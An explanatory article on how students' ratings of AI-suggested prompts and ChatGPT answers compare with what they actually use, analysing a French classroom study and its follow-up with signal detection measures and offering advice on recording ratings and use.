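# Students' ratings of AI output and what they go on to use

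## Ratings, use and quality as three separate measurements

In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave French students aged 14 and 15 ready-made questions to put to ChatGPT and asked them whether each one was any good. When the students said no, they still used the question 75.9% of the time.

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types. A prompt is the question or instruction the person sends. A suggestion is anything a program, teacher or researcher offers for a student to use, such as a ready-made prompt, a hint, a revision to an essay or a finished answer.

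Students' ratings of an AI system's suggestions and their use of those suggestions both serve as evidence of how well the system works. Developers train AI assistants on human feedback, such as ratings of answers. Online platforms mostly infer what users want from what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider it a mistake to assume that behavior reveals what users want. If ratings and use disagree for the same students, anyone comparing them has to work out what each one measured.

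### Rating, use, quality and learning

A rating is what a student says about the quality or usefulness of one suggestion. In the French study, the student chose between saying that the prompt was good for exploring the task with ChatGPT and saying that it was not. Use is what the student then does with the suggestion, as a log or an observer records it. The student may send, accept, copy or edit it, or leave it alone. Students' accounts of their habits in interviews do not count as use, because memory and embarrassment can distort them.

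A student can rate a suggestion highly and use it even though it is bad. Detecting this requires an independent quality measure, meaning a judgement that does not come from the student using the suggestion. Without one, researchers cannot tell a perceptive student from one who likes everything. An expert can score the output against a rubric, a researcher can plant a flaw and see who notices, or a program can test whether the answer is correct. Abdelghani and colleagues had two such measures. They wrote some prompts with a clear goal and enough context and left others vague, and they also marked ChatGPT's answers by hand as high-level (explaining a mechanism, say) or low-level (isolated, vague or circular). Experts can be wrong too, and here the research team was marking answers to prompts that it had partly written itself.

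A learning outcome is what the student can do later without the AI. Psychologists distinguish this from performance, which is how well someone does while they still have help. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, give the example of a student who crams the night before a test and does well, but cannot recall or apply the material afterwards. The short explanations that the French students wrote at the end of each task fall somewhere between performance and learning, because the students had to use their own words but wrote straight after consulting ChatGPT.

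AI can improve the work students produce with it and either help or harm their later performance without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and only some were allowed to use AI. Graders scored the AI group's essays 0.34 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). A week later everyone wrote another essay without AI, and the AI group still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on average. Students who had the AI do the writing for them also submitted better essays at first, but their advantage was gone a week later. That comparison is weak evidence, because these students made up only 9% of the AI users and had chosen for themselves how to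 use the tool. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students, in which practice with GPT-4 raised performance on the practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without it by 17%.

Contractor and Reyes also found that 88% of users called AI helpful for the learning task. Students could truthfully say this whether they wanted a clear explanation or a finished essay, so the rating cannot replace a test a week later.

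### The two forms of the gap

Leaving quality and learning aside for a moment, ratings and use combine in four ways:

| | Student uses the suggestion | Student does not use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Student rates it good** | Use follows the rating | Neglect of something the student rated good |
| **Student rates it poor** | Use of something the student rated poor | Use follows the rating |

The rating–use gap occurs when students' use of AI output doesn't match their ratings of it. It has two forms. Students may rate output poorly but use it anyway, as the French students did (lower left cell), or rate it highly but not use it, as when a student praises a hint and then ignores it (upper right cell).

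Total ratings and total use do not show whether students use the suggestions they rate good. Suppose two classes each see 100 suggestions, rate 50 good and 50 poor, and use 60. Class A uses 45 of the suggestions it rated good and 15 of those it rated poor, or 90% against 30%. Class B uses 30 of each, or 60% against 60%. The totals are identical, but ratings predict use well in Class A and do not predict it at all in Class B. Seeing this difference requires linking each rating to what the same student did with the same suggestion.

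The two off-diagonal cells do not necessarily represent mistakes. A student may recognise a good prompt and still prefer to write their own, a possibility Abdelghani and colleagues expressly allow for. More generally, the table does not show whether the ratings were right.

People often confuse the rating–use gap with a similar-looking pair of errors from research on automation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice. The older terms are misuse and disuse. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, illustrate misuse with pilots who failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. These terms compare use with quality, whereas the rating–use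 gap compares use with the user's own opinion.

Comparing a student's ratings with their use of AI output can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing their use with the output's quality. A student who rates a wrong answer as good and copies it has over-relied on the AI, even though their rating matches their use. If a student rates a sound hint as useless but follows it anyway, their rating and use differ, but they benefit from the hint. A large gap between ratings and use therefore doesn't prove that students are behaving badly, and closing it would help only if their ratings were accurate.

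### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is the behavior of acting on that help. A person can rely on something without trusting it, as when a commuter doubts that the bus will come on time but waits for it because no other bus runs.

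A rating concerns one item, while trust is a general impression of a system. A student who thinks highly of ChatGPT can still find a particular prompt badly worded, which is one reason a questionnaire about attitudes to AI is a poor substitute for asking about each suggestion.

Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on, because doing so takes more effort than it saves, or because people do not always do what they intend. People may also rely on a machine they do not trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer-science graduate students, who described AI as error-prone but used it heavily, and who respected their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. One student called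 AI terrible at mathematics but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The study shows that low trust and heavy reliance can coexist in one person without confusion, but it cannot show how common this is, because it had only eight participants, all describing their own habits.

### Stated and revealed preference

Economists similarly distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones. A stated preference is what people say they want, as when a smoker tells a survey that she wants to quit. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from people's choices, as when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. The revealed-preference approach goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938.

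In the French study, the rating is the stated preference and use is the revealed one. Other papers apply these labels differently, which can easily confuse a reader moving from education research to AI research. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who first reported how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 actual responses. In that paper, the general priorities are the stated preferences and the ratings are the revealed ones. Participants did not have to do anything with a response after rating it, so these "revealed preferences" are not direct evidence of use.

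The usual instinct, especially among people who work with data, is that actions speak louder than words. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, give good reasons to doubt it. They separate revealed preferences from normative preferences, by which they mean a person's actual interests, and they list five circumstances in which the two are likely to differ:

- the person passively accepts a default;
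- the choice is complicated;
- the person has little experience of it;
- someone is marketing one of the options;
- the costs and benefits arrive at different times.

Their evidence on defaults includes four companies where employees had to sign up for a retirement savings plan. Six months after being hired, between 25% and 43% had joined. Where the company enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. Each group's choices, taken alone, would seem to reveal a clear view about saving, but the two views would be incompatible. A ready-made prompt resembles a default in one respect, because using it saves the student from having to write another. Several of the other circumstances also apply to schoolwork. Students are often new to the material, and the benefit of a question that takes effort comes later than the effort.

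Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. With salad, refilling the bowl might have been right. The host cannot tell from consumption alone whether the guest wants a refill.

People may misreport what influenced them, probably less from dishonesty than from not knowing. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 American adults AI-written summaries of product reviews alongside the reviews themselves, and measured how far opinions of the product shifted after each. Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary had the larger influence in about 27–28%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they measured opinions and buying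 intentions on five-point scales rather than real purchases. Self-reports still have some value, because participants' rankings agreed with the more influential source about two-thirds of the time.

People may also know what they want but be unable to put it into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to choose between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. On average, the AI correctly predicted 74% of a person's later choices when given only their past choices, and 71% when given only their written instructions. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choice data, which suggests that people had trouble writing the instructions. About half of the participants conveyed their preferences better through choices, a quarter did better in words, and for the remaining quarter it made no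 difference.

This is evidence for relying on what people do, but only when the aim is to predict what they will do next. Ellis and Huang scored each method by how well it predicted more choices, and past behaviour should be good at predicting future behaviour, including bad habits. Students' past clicks are therefore the first thing to check when forecasting which suggestions they will click on, but they don't show which suggestions are good for them. Beshears and colleagues take the sensible middle position that self-reports cannot be taken at face value, but that it would be strange to work out a person's real interests without considering that person's own view.

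### Measuring whether students can tell good from bad

Whether ratings deserve weight depends on whether students can tell good suggestions from bad ones. The share of good suggestions that a student calls good is misleading on its own, because a student who calls 95% of the good ones good might also call 93% of the bad ones good.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to discriminate from the general leaning towards one answer. Psychologists often use it to study perception, but Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that it applies wherever people have to discriminate between two types of stimuli. It needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of good items that the student calls good, and the false-alarm rate is the share of bad items that the student calls good. An independent quality measure has to sort the items into good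 and bad beforehand. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% becomes zero, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative.

A student who calls 65% of good items good and 55% of bad items good has a d′ of about 0.26, since z(0.65) is about 0.385 and z(0.55) is about 0.126. A d′ of zero is chance. With equal numbers of good and bad items, this student would classify 55% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. MRC CBU's *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, a table from a brain-research unit in Cambridge, lists a d′ of 1.81 for a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%.

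Abdelghani and colleagues describe d′ as the z-value of the difference between the two rates. Taken literally, this would give z(0.10) = −1.28 in this example. The standard formula gives a different result because it converts each rate to a z-value before subtracting.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains the idea behind the formula for the case of seeing a faint stimulus, and the same idea applies to rating suggestions. Each suggestion gives the student a noisy impression of its quality. Impressions of bad suggestions form one bell curve and impressions of good ones form another, which is further to the right if the student can tell them apart at all. The student says "good" whenever an impression passes some threshold. In the simple version of the theory, both curves have the same width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in units of that width.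 At a d′ of 0.26, the curves share about 90% of their area.

A stricter student has a higher threshold, but the curves stay the same. Someone who approves 45% of good items and 35% of bad ones also has a d′ of 0.26, despite approving far fewer suggestions than the lenient student. The criterion c measures how lenient or strict a student is, and *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives it as minus half the sum of the two z-values. It is about −0.26 for the lenient student and +0.26 for the strict one.

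Small samples can make d′ impossible to calculate. A student who sees three good prompts and approves all three has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy adds 0.5 to the count of approvals and 0.5 to the count of rejections, which changes the hit rate to 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. Even then, a d′ based on a handful of items is a rough estimate for any one student, and averages over many students are safer.

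One can also compute d′ from use, by counting a suggestion as accepted when the student sends it, but this measures which prompts students choose to use rather than how well they judge them. A student who spots every bad prompt but sends all the prompts anyway, good and bad, would have a high d′ from ratings and a d′ of zero from use. Abdelghani and colleagues used the ratings so that students who preferred to write their own prompts would not appear unable to recognise good ones.

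## The classroom study in which students used prompts they had judged inefficient

Abdelghani and colleagues released their paper in May 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Both versions describe the same 63 students. The usage percentages come from the revision, but some details that help interpret them, such as the full wording of the rating options, are in the first version. The versions are inconsistent in a few places, and some of the figures don't add up.

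### The tasks and the suggested prompts

The researchers recruited 73 students from four middle schools in south-western France, two public and two private. They dropped ten who had left a task or questionnaire unfinished, so the remaining 63 are probably a little more diligent than their classes overall. Students worked in groups of ten and had an hour for the six science tasks, or ten minutes each.

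The study used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. GPT-3.5 stopped being ChatGPT's default model in July 2024, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT's free tier just got its biggest upgrade since 2022* (2024).

Students received the tasks on paper, so they could not paste them into ChatGPT, and part of the information was in a picture. In the fossil task, a girl called Yara is reading about how scientists use rock layers to tell the age of fossils. The student has to work out which fossils in the picture are the oldest. A good answer is that the fossils in the deepest layer are the oldest.

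Each sheet also included one suggested prompt. Some students doing the fossil task got "What are the oldest fossils?", which the researchers classed as inefficient because ChatGPT, which had not seen the picture, could only answer in general terms. Others got "At what depth in a rock's layers can we find the oldest fossils?", which the researchers classed as efficient. Every student saw three efficient and three inefficient prompts across the six tasks, arranged roughly at random.

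For each task, the student:

1. reported how confident they were of already knowing the answer;
2. rated the suggested prompt as good or not good;
3. said whether they would use it or write their own;
4. questioned ChatGPT for as long as they liked, rating every answer from 1 to 3;
5. wrote a solution of up to three sentences in their own words.

The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggested prompts, so a student who rated one as poor was criticising a question from the adults running the session. Only the answer ratings in step 4 concern AI output. The behaviour that corresponds to those ratings is different, because a student who thinks ChatGPT's answer is poor can act on that opinion by asking a follow-up question.

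| | Suggested prompts | ChatGPT's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Who produced them** | The researchers | ChatGPT |
| **How students rated them** | Good or not good | 1, 2 or 3 |
| **How a student could act on a poor rating** | Write another prompt | Ask a follow-up question |
| **Average d′ of the ratings** | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The study's best-known result, that students used prompts they had called poor, comes entirely from prompts that a researcher suggested. It applies to AI suggestions only if students treat a chatbot's suggestions much as they treat a researcher's.

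### Use after good and poor ratings

Students used 84.9% of the prompts they had rated good and 75.9% of those they had rated poor, a difference of nine percentage points. In the invented Class A, where ratings predicted use well, the difference was 60 points.

The students were more likely to do the extra work of writing their own prompt when they disliked a suggestion, but they didn't do it very often whether they liked the suggestion or not. They wrote their own for 24.1% of the suggestions they disliked and 15.1% of those they liked, a ratio of about 1.6.

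Nine points is also an imprecise estimate. The 63 students made six ratings each, or 378 in total. If about half of those ratings were good and half poor, which is close to the most favourable case for precision, the margin of error would be about eight points. It would probably be wider after accounting for the repeated ratings from each student. The true effect could therefore be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be near 60 points.

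Another usage figure in the revision can't be right. The paper reports that 94.1% of students used a suggestion at least once, but the counts imply 61 of the 63 students, or 96.8%. No whole number of students out of 63 gives 94.1%, since 59 would be 93.7% and 60 would be 95.2%. Nothing important depends on this figure, because nearly everyone used a suggestion either way, but the error is a reason to check the other figures.

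According to the first version, students announced on a web page whether they would use the prompt before they sent anything to ChatGPT. The researchers could also see every message. If the usage percentages are based on the announcements, they measure what students decided to do, and a few students may have changed their minds once they started typing. The suggestion was on paper, so students had to type it out to use it, which took slightly more effort than clicking a button would.

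### The wording of the poor rating

In the first version, the option for a poor prompt said that this was not a good question for the task and added, "I will formulate my own question". The revision describes the option without this second part. The same students could have seen only one wording, so one of the two descriptions is incomplete.

If students saw the longer wording, no option fitted a student who thought a prompt was poor but meant to use it anyway. Some of these students may have ticked "good", in which case the study understates how often students used prompts they disliked. Others may have ticked "not a good question", intending to write their own, then found that harder than they expected and used the prompt after all. Abandoning a plan in this way is not quite the same as using a prompt despite a settled low opinion of it, and the 75.9% could include many students who did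 so.

The longer wording also undermines the decision to calculate d′ from ratings rather than from use. A student who recognised a good prompt but preferred their own words might well tick the option that mentions writing one's own, and that preference would then be counted as a misjudgement.

Still, the wording can't easily explain the gap between ratings and use. Students who gave a prompt the poor rating also promised not to use it, which should have narrowed the gap, yet they went on to use three-quarters of those prompts. The more worrying possibility is that some students didn't think very hard about the rating, because they had six tasks to finish in an hour and several boxes to tick for each.

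### Telling efficient prompts from inefficient ones

The average d′ for prompts was 0.19. A student who favoured neither answer would get this score by classifying about 54% of the prompts correctly. The first version reports a standard deviation of 0.8 and a p-value of 0.08 for the difference from zero, so the data are compatible with no ability to classify the prompts, but also with a d′ of about 0.39, which would mean 58% correct.

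Students whose ratings barely distinguish efficient prompts from inefficient ones would gain little by following those ratings, because they would reject almost as many efficient prompts as inefficient ones. The gap between their ratings and the prompts they used therefore may not mean that they knew better and failed to act on it.

The differences between students in d′ that Abdelghani and colleagues describe as substantial are no larger than chance would produce. With only three prompts of each kind, a student's hit rate can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one, and after the usual correction for extreme values, changing a single rating moves d′ by almost a whole unit. The observed standard deviation was 0.8. Students who approved 80% of prompts at random would show a standard deviation of about 0.9, and students who tossed a coin would show about 1.1. The study therefore gives little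 reason to think that some students were good at judging prompts and others bad.

Students may also have had reasonable grounds for disagreeing with the researchers' labels. The fossil prompt they labelled efficient asks at what depth the oldest fossils lie. The researchers' examples of unsatisfactory answers to this task include one that places the oldest fossils 50 km down and another that talks about metres and tens of metres. These are quite natural replies to a question about depth. A student who expected such answers and rated the prompt as poor would have counted as making a mistake.

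The first version's appendix, which lists both prompts for every task, almost certainly swaps the two for a task about the phases of the moon. It puts "What will Freya see a week from now?" in the efficient column and a question that names the moon's current phase in the inefficient one. This is probably a slip in the table, but if the data contain the same error, correct judgments of that task lowered students' d′. The error would affect only one of the twelve tasks.

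The researchers' labels did generally predict whether ChatGPT would give a valid answer, though. Science teachers reviewed the tasks, and the team tested the prompts beforehand and later marked whether each answer students received contained the information the task required. Suggested prompts labelled efficient led to valid answers most often, followed by students' own prompts and then suggested prompts labelled inefficient. This ranking is relevant to whether it was reasonable for students to use a suggested prompt they disliked, since the alternative was to write their own.

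It is harder to say how much better the efficient prompts were, because the reported differences are inconsistent. The first version compares the three kinds of prompt with a logistic regression, which expresses differences in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of getting a valid answer). These differences should add up. Judging by the midpoints of the reported intervals, students' own prompts beat inefficient ones by 0.61 and efficient prompts beat students' own by 0.88, so efficient prompts should beat inefficient ones by 1.49. However, the interval for that comparison is centred on 2.79. A difference of 1.49 means that an efficient prompt multiplied the odds of a valid answer by about 4, while 2.79 means that it multiplied them by about 16. Either would be a big effect, but students' ratings hardly reflected it.

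### Ratings of ChatGPT's answers

Students gave a rating of 2 or 3 to 71.4% of ChatGPT's low-level answers and 75.9% of its high-level ones. (It is a coincidence that students also used 75.9% of the prompts they had rated poorly.) The average d′ for answers was 0.07, which corresponds to about 51% correct for an unbiased student. The first version reports a negative test statistic for this positive average, which must be a sign error, but with a p-value of 0.65 the result is still indistinguishable from chance. Students did no better on topics where they had said they were confident they knew the answer.

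The percentages depend on counting a 2 as acceptance, which is questionable. In the first version's account of the procedure, a 2 means that the answer gives general or incomplete information and doesn't exactly solve the task, so a student who picks it has noticed a fault. Elsewhere in the same version, a 2 means that the answer is clear but contains the solution only implicitly, which sounds more like mild approval.

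Combining 2s and 3s could hide students' ability to tell answers apart. If they gave most high-level answers a 3 and most low-level answers a 2, they would be distinguishing them rather well, but the share rated 2 or 3 would be nearly identical for both. However, the first version reports that students tended to give a 3 to answers the research team had marked unsatisfactory. If so, they were not just being polite about answers they knew to be incomplete. The full distribution of 1s, 2s and 3s for each kind of answer would show how much the choice of cut-off matters.

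Students asked ChatGPT only 22 follow-up questions across 378 tasks, which gives a rough upper limit on how often they acted on their own low ratings. They gave the lowest rating, a 1, to 28.6% of low-level answers and 24.1% of high-level ones, so at least 24.1% of all answers received it. If every task produced at least one rated answer, at least 91 answers were rated 1. Even if all 22 follow-ups came after such answers, students would have asked no further question about three-quarters of the time.

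This is the closest the study comes to measuring a gap between how students rated AI output and whether they used it, and the result is consistent with the one for prompts. It should be interpreted more cautiously, because not asking a follow-up is weak evidence that a student accepted an answer. The student might have given up on ChatGPT and written the solution from memory, or moved on because time was short. The researchers excluded solutions that students had simply copied from ChatGPT, so the success scores can't show how often students used an answer unchanged.

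The two versions give very different rates for follow-up questions, and both rates are uncertain. The revision gives 31.8%, which matches 7 out of 22. It may be the share of the 22 follow-ups that came in a particular situation, rather than how often students in that situation asked one. The second reading seems unlikely because, even if all 22 follow-ups came after unsatisfactory answers, a rate of 31.8% would mean students received at most 69 such answers, and they probably received many more. The first version gives an average of 8% per student after answers that the research team had marked as unsatisfactory, and it counts reworded prompts as well as follow-ups. The standard deviation was 20 percentage points, which suggests that most students never did either and a few did so fairly often.

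### Task success and the questionnaires

On average, students solved 51% of the tasks. The first version mistakenly calls this "chance-level". Guessing between two options would give 50%, but these students had to write explanations, such as how fossils are dated, and they could not get those right half the time by luck. The result is disappointing because ChatGPT could have supplied what students needed for every task if they had asked it well.

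More successful students tended to receive more valid answers, have a higher d′ for answers and ask follow-ups after unsatisfactory ones. A statistical model based on these measures accounted for 81% of the variation between students in the first version. Stronger students may do more of everything that helps, so teaching students to ask follow-ups might not raise their scores by as much as the model implies. The whole study also had only 22 follow-ups, so that part of the model depends on a handful of students.

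Before the tasks, students also filled in two questionnaires. One covered attitudes to AI, and its first section asked mostly about experience and self-assessed knowledge, with statements such as "I know ChatGPT's limitations." Students who scored higher on this section were slightly worse at telling efficient prompts from inefficient ones and at judging answers (a correlation of −0.30 in both cases, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). The other questionnaire covered metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking. Students who rated themselves higher on it were better at judging prompts (0.30), but the link with judging answers was weaker and not statistically significant (0.20).

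The evidence that familiarity with AI makes students overconfident is thin. The first version describes the p-values for the two prompt correlations, 0.018 and 0.022, as corrected for multiple comparisons. But a correlation of 0.30 among 63 people has a p-value of about 0.017 before any correction, so the reported values seem to be uncorrected. Correcting for the several questionnaire scales would raise both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

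Two other correlations in the first version are suspiciously strong. Students' d′ for prompts correlates at 0.86 with both how often they got satisfactory answers and their d′ for answers. A student's opinion of a prompt can affect ChatGPT's answer only by changing what the student sends, and opinions changed that by nine points. A measure based on six ticks, with no more spread than guessing would produce, also shouldn't correlate this strongly with much else. Perhaps the calculations share a component that the paper doesn't mention.

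In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks with 116 students and did not find the questionnaire links again. Task performance correlated at 0.01 with scores on the AI questionnaire and at 0.04 with metacognition scores. Neither questionnaire predicted how students handled prompts, answers or follow-ups. The second sample is nearly twice as large as the first, so the original correlations were probably due to chance or at least much too high.

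### The second study, with a newer model

Clerc's team worked in one French school with students aged 13 to 15. Most used GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) describes as the company's most cost-efficient small model. Two days before the tasks, 76 students attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work, how they fail and how to question them. The other 40 had no training, so they are the natural group to compare with the 2025 study.

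These untrained students accepted 79.2% of the efficient prompts and 66.7% of the inefficient ones, which lacked necessary information. Their average d′ was 0.28, making them somewhat more selective than the earlier students. After accepting an inefficient prompt, they asked a follow-up question 27.9% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 8% in the earlier study, which concerns unsatisfactory answers rather than inefficient prompts. Their average score was 10.29 out of 20, about the same proportion as before, although the marking was more generous to partial answers and GPT-4o did most of it. At least on these tasks, using a newer model did not obviously make up for poor prompts.

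The second study can't confirm the gap, because Clerc and colleagues recorded whether students accepted each prompt but report no separate rating of it. Their data don't distinguish students who saw that a prompt was missing something and sent it anyway from students who noticed nothing.

Students who had attended the workshop accepted fewer of the inefficient prompts (51.5%) than untrained students did, and followed up much more often after accepting one (59.2%). Yet their d′ of 0.53 was not significantly higher than the untrained students' 0.28. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop may have improved students' ability to notice problems less than it strengthened the link between noticing a problem and acting on it. Training with that effect should narrow the gap between rating and use, and the higher rate of follow-up questions is consistent with this explanation. But the researchers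 calculated d′ from acceptance, so it can't separate students' judgement from their willingness to act on it. They also assigned students by class timetable rather than individually at random, so the groups may have differed to begin with.

Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that students normally write their own prompts rather than decide whether to accept someone else's. They recommend treating acceptance as a test of whether students noticed the missing information. But students in the 2025 study used three-quarters of the prompts they had just called poor, so accepting a prompt is weak evidence that a student saw nothing wrong with it.

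## How to record ratings and use so that they can be compared

Clerc and colleagues had no separate ratings to compare with use, and Abdelghani and colleagues may have mixed students' opinions of a prompt with their plans for it. Researchers planning a new study can avoid these problems by making several decisions before the students start. Those who already have data can use the same decisions to work out which comparisons it supports.

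### Choose what students rate

Students can rate a suggestion, an answer, the whole tool or their own learning. The right choice depends on which behaviour the researcher wants to compare with the rating. A rating of a suggested prompt can be compared with whether the student sends it, and a rating of an answer with whether the student copies it or asks a follow-up question.

A rating of the whole tool takes only one question at the end of term, but it can't be matched to any single action. Raees and Papangelis cite recent evidence that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Students' ratings of their own learning can help a teacher review a course, but the right comparison for them is a later test taken without the AI.

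The researcher also has to decide when to ask for ratings. A student who has tried a suggestion knows more about it, but using it may have changed their opinion. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that nothing measured before the task predicted which undergraduates would over-rely on a chatbot, but the trust they reported afterwards correlated with over-reliance at 0.44. A rating given afterwards can't show whether trust grew during the task and led students to accept bad advice, or whether accepting the advice led them to trust the chatbot.

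The wording of a scale can cause the same problem. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI tutor in a programming course at Berkeley, where the top rating was "helpful, all fixed" and the next was "helpful, not all fixed". Students could know whether the advice had fixed everything only after trying it, so their ratings would agree with use to some extent even if they were poor judges of advice. To measure the gap between ratings and use, it is better to ask for the rating before students try the advice. A researcher who also wants to know how useful the advice turned out to be can ask again later and store that answer separately.

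### Ask about quality and intention separately

The simplest way to avoid the French study's ambiguous option is to ask two questions, such as "Is this a good question to ask for this task?" and "Will you use it?" The second question takes a few more seconds but separates students who plan to use a prompt they dislike from those who plan to write their own and then give up.

The main argument against the second question is that asking people what they intend to do can change what they do. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of this effect and found an average increase in the behaviour of 0.24 standard deviations, with larger effects among students and for things that are easy to do. On a standard conversion, that would raise use from 75% to about 82%. This rise of about seven points is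 nearly as large as the nine-point difference between well-rated and poorly rated prompts in the French study. A reasonable compromise is to ask every student about quality and a random half about intention.

### Define use and log it

"Use" can mean several different events, and each leaves something open:

| Logged event | What the student did | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Sent** | Put the prompt to the chatbot | Whether they read the answer |
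| **Accepted** | Inserted the suggestion | Whether they kept it |
| **Copied** | Took text from an answer | Where they put it |
| **Edited** | Changed the suggestion | Whether they improved it |
| **Submitted** | Left it in the finished work | Whether they understood it |
| **Followed up** | Asked another question | Whether they were dissatisfied |

The researcher should choose the main definition of use before looking at the data, because the size of the gap between ratings and use may depend on it. Writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026) often treated AI suggestions as template text that they could modify, and readily accepted ones they only loosely agreed with. Counting acceptances would include all of these as use, while comparing the suggestions with the finished text would show how much the writers kept. For a ready-made prompt, the natural definition of use is sending it. For a revision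 to an essay, the text that remains in the submitted version is usually more informative than the click that inserted it.

Logs are also incomplete. The keystroke software in *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) recorded every paste into students' code, but not whether text from outside the editor came from a chatbot, a website or a friend.

Niousha and colleagues inferred use from students' next submissions. They had GPT-4.1 classify whether each sentence of the tutor's feedback had influenced the student's changes and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of two people, but this was checked on only 20 interactions. A more basic problem is that a student may fix a bug in the way the tutor suggested without having read the suggestion. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that large rewrites make it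 harder still to tell what prompted a change.

### Don't rely on students' accounts of their use

Asking students what they did is easy, and it covers tools that a researcher can't monitor, such as a chatbot on a student's phone. The answers may be accurate enough to show broad patterns. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at a liberal arts college, found that students most often used AI to explain concepts, and studies of chat logs elsewhere found similar patterns. Some of those logs came from students who had volunteered to share them, so they are an imperfect check on what students report.

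Self-reports are much weaker for individual suggestions. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, how much students thought they over-relied on the chatbot had a correlation of only 0.355 with their measured over-reliance, which accounts for about 13% of the variation between students. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) warns that survey respondents may interpret the word "use" differently and may hide AI use that could damage their reputation.

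Frequency questions also miss what students do with the AI's reply. *Patterns of Learner–AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (Lepp, 2026) asked 210 students how often they used AI to generate code, find errors and get explanations. A student who asked for code every week and discarded it all would give the same answer as one who submitted it all.

Students have reason to understate use they think is improper and to overstate the careful habits a teacher wants to see. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (Shakil, Denny and colleagues, 2027) describes three years of essay assignments in a first-year computing course in Auckland. In 2026, 81% of AI users said they had rejected or modified AI suggestions on the first essay, and 84% on the second. These figures seem to contradict the French results, but the assignment told students to reject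 any suggestion that changed their argument, so a student who reported accepting everything would have been admitting to ignoring the instructions. The assignment also required a form disclosing AI use, with zero marks for leaving it out, and gave a quarter of the marks for a written reflection that covered how students had used AI.

The percentages count students rather than suggestions. A student who accepted nineteen suggestions and changed one could truthfully report having modified AI output, so the 84% could be accurate even if students accepted nearly every suggestion.

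Markers saw critical engagement with AI in 81% of first essays and 77% of second ones, but this is not an independent check, because a student's own description of what they had rejected could count as evidence. Shakil and colleagues didn't test whether different markers would agree, and they treat students' reports of checking AI output only as supporting evidence. The draft that each student wrote for the assignment before using AI is more useful, because comparing it with the final essay shows what changed. Finding the suggestions that the student turned down would also require the chat transcript, because those suggestions don't appear in the essay.

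*Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (Dan, 2026) compares how much AI involvement online graduate students wanted in twelve academic tasks with how much they reported. On most tasks, they wanted more than they reported. Both measures are self-reports, so the gap doesn't establish that students neglect help they value. The question about use also combines capability and use, because it asks how capable current AI systems are "reflected by how you actually use AI for that task". A student who thinks AI drafts excellent emails but prefers to write her own has no good way to answer.

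Dan also excluded 13 of the 57 respondents because they rarely or never used AI for coursework, which probably raised the average for use. The analysis compares averages for each task, so it doesn't show whether the students who wanted more AI were the ones who used little of it.

### Link each rating to the same suggestion

The most useful record has one row for every suggestion shown to a student. The row identifies the student and the suggestion, and holds the rating, any stated intention, what the student did and when, and an independent measure of quality if there is one. A researcher can calculate class averages from these rows later, but cannot recover the rows from the averages.

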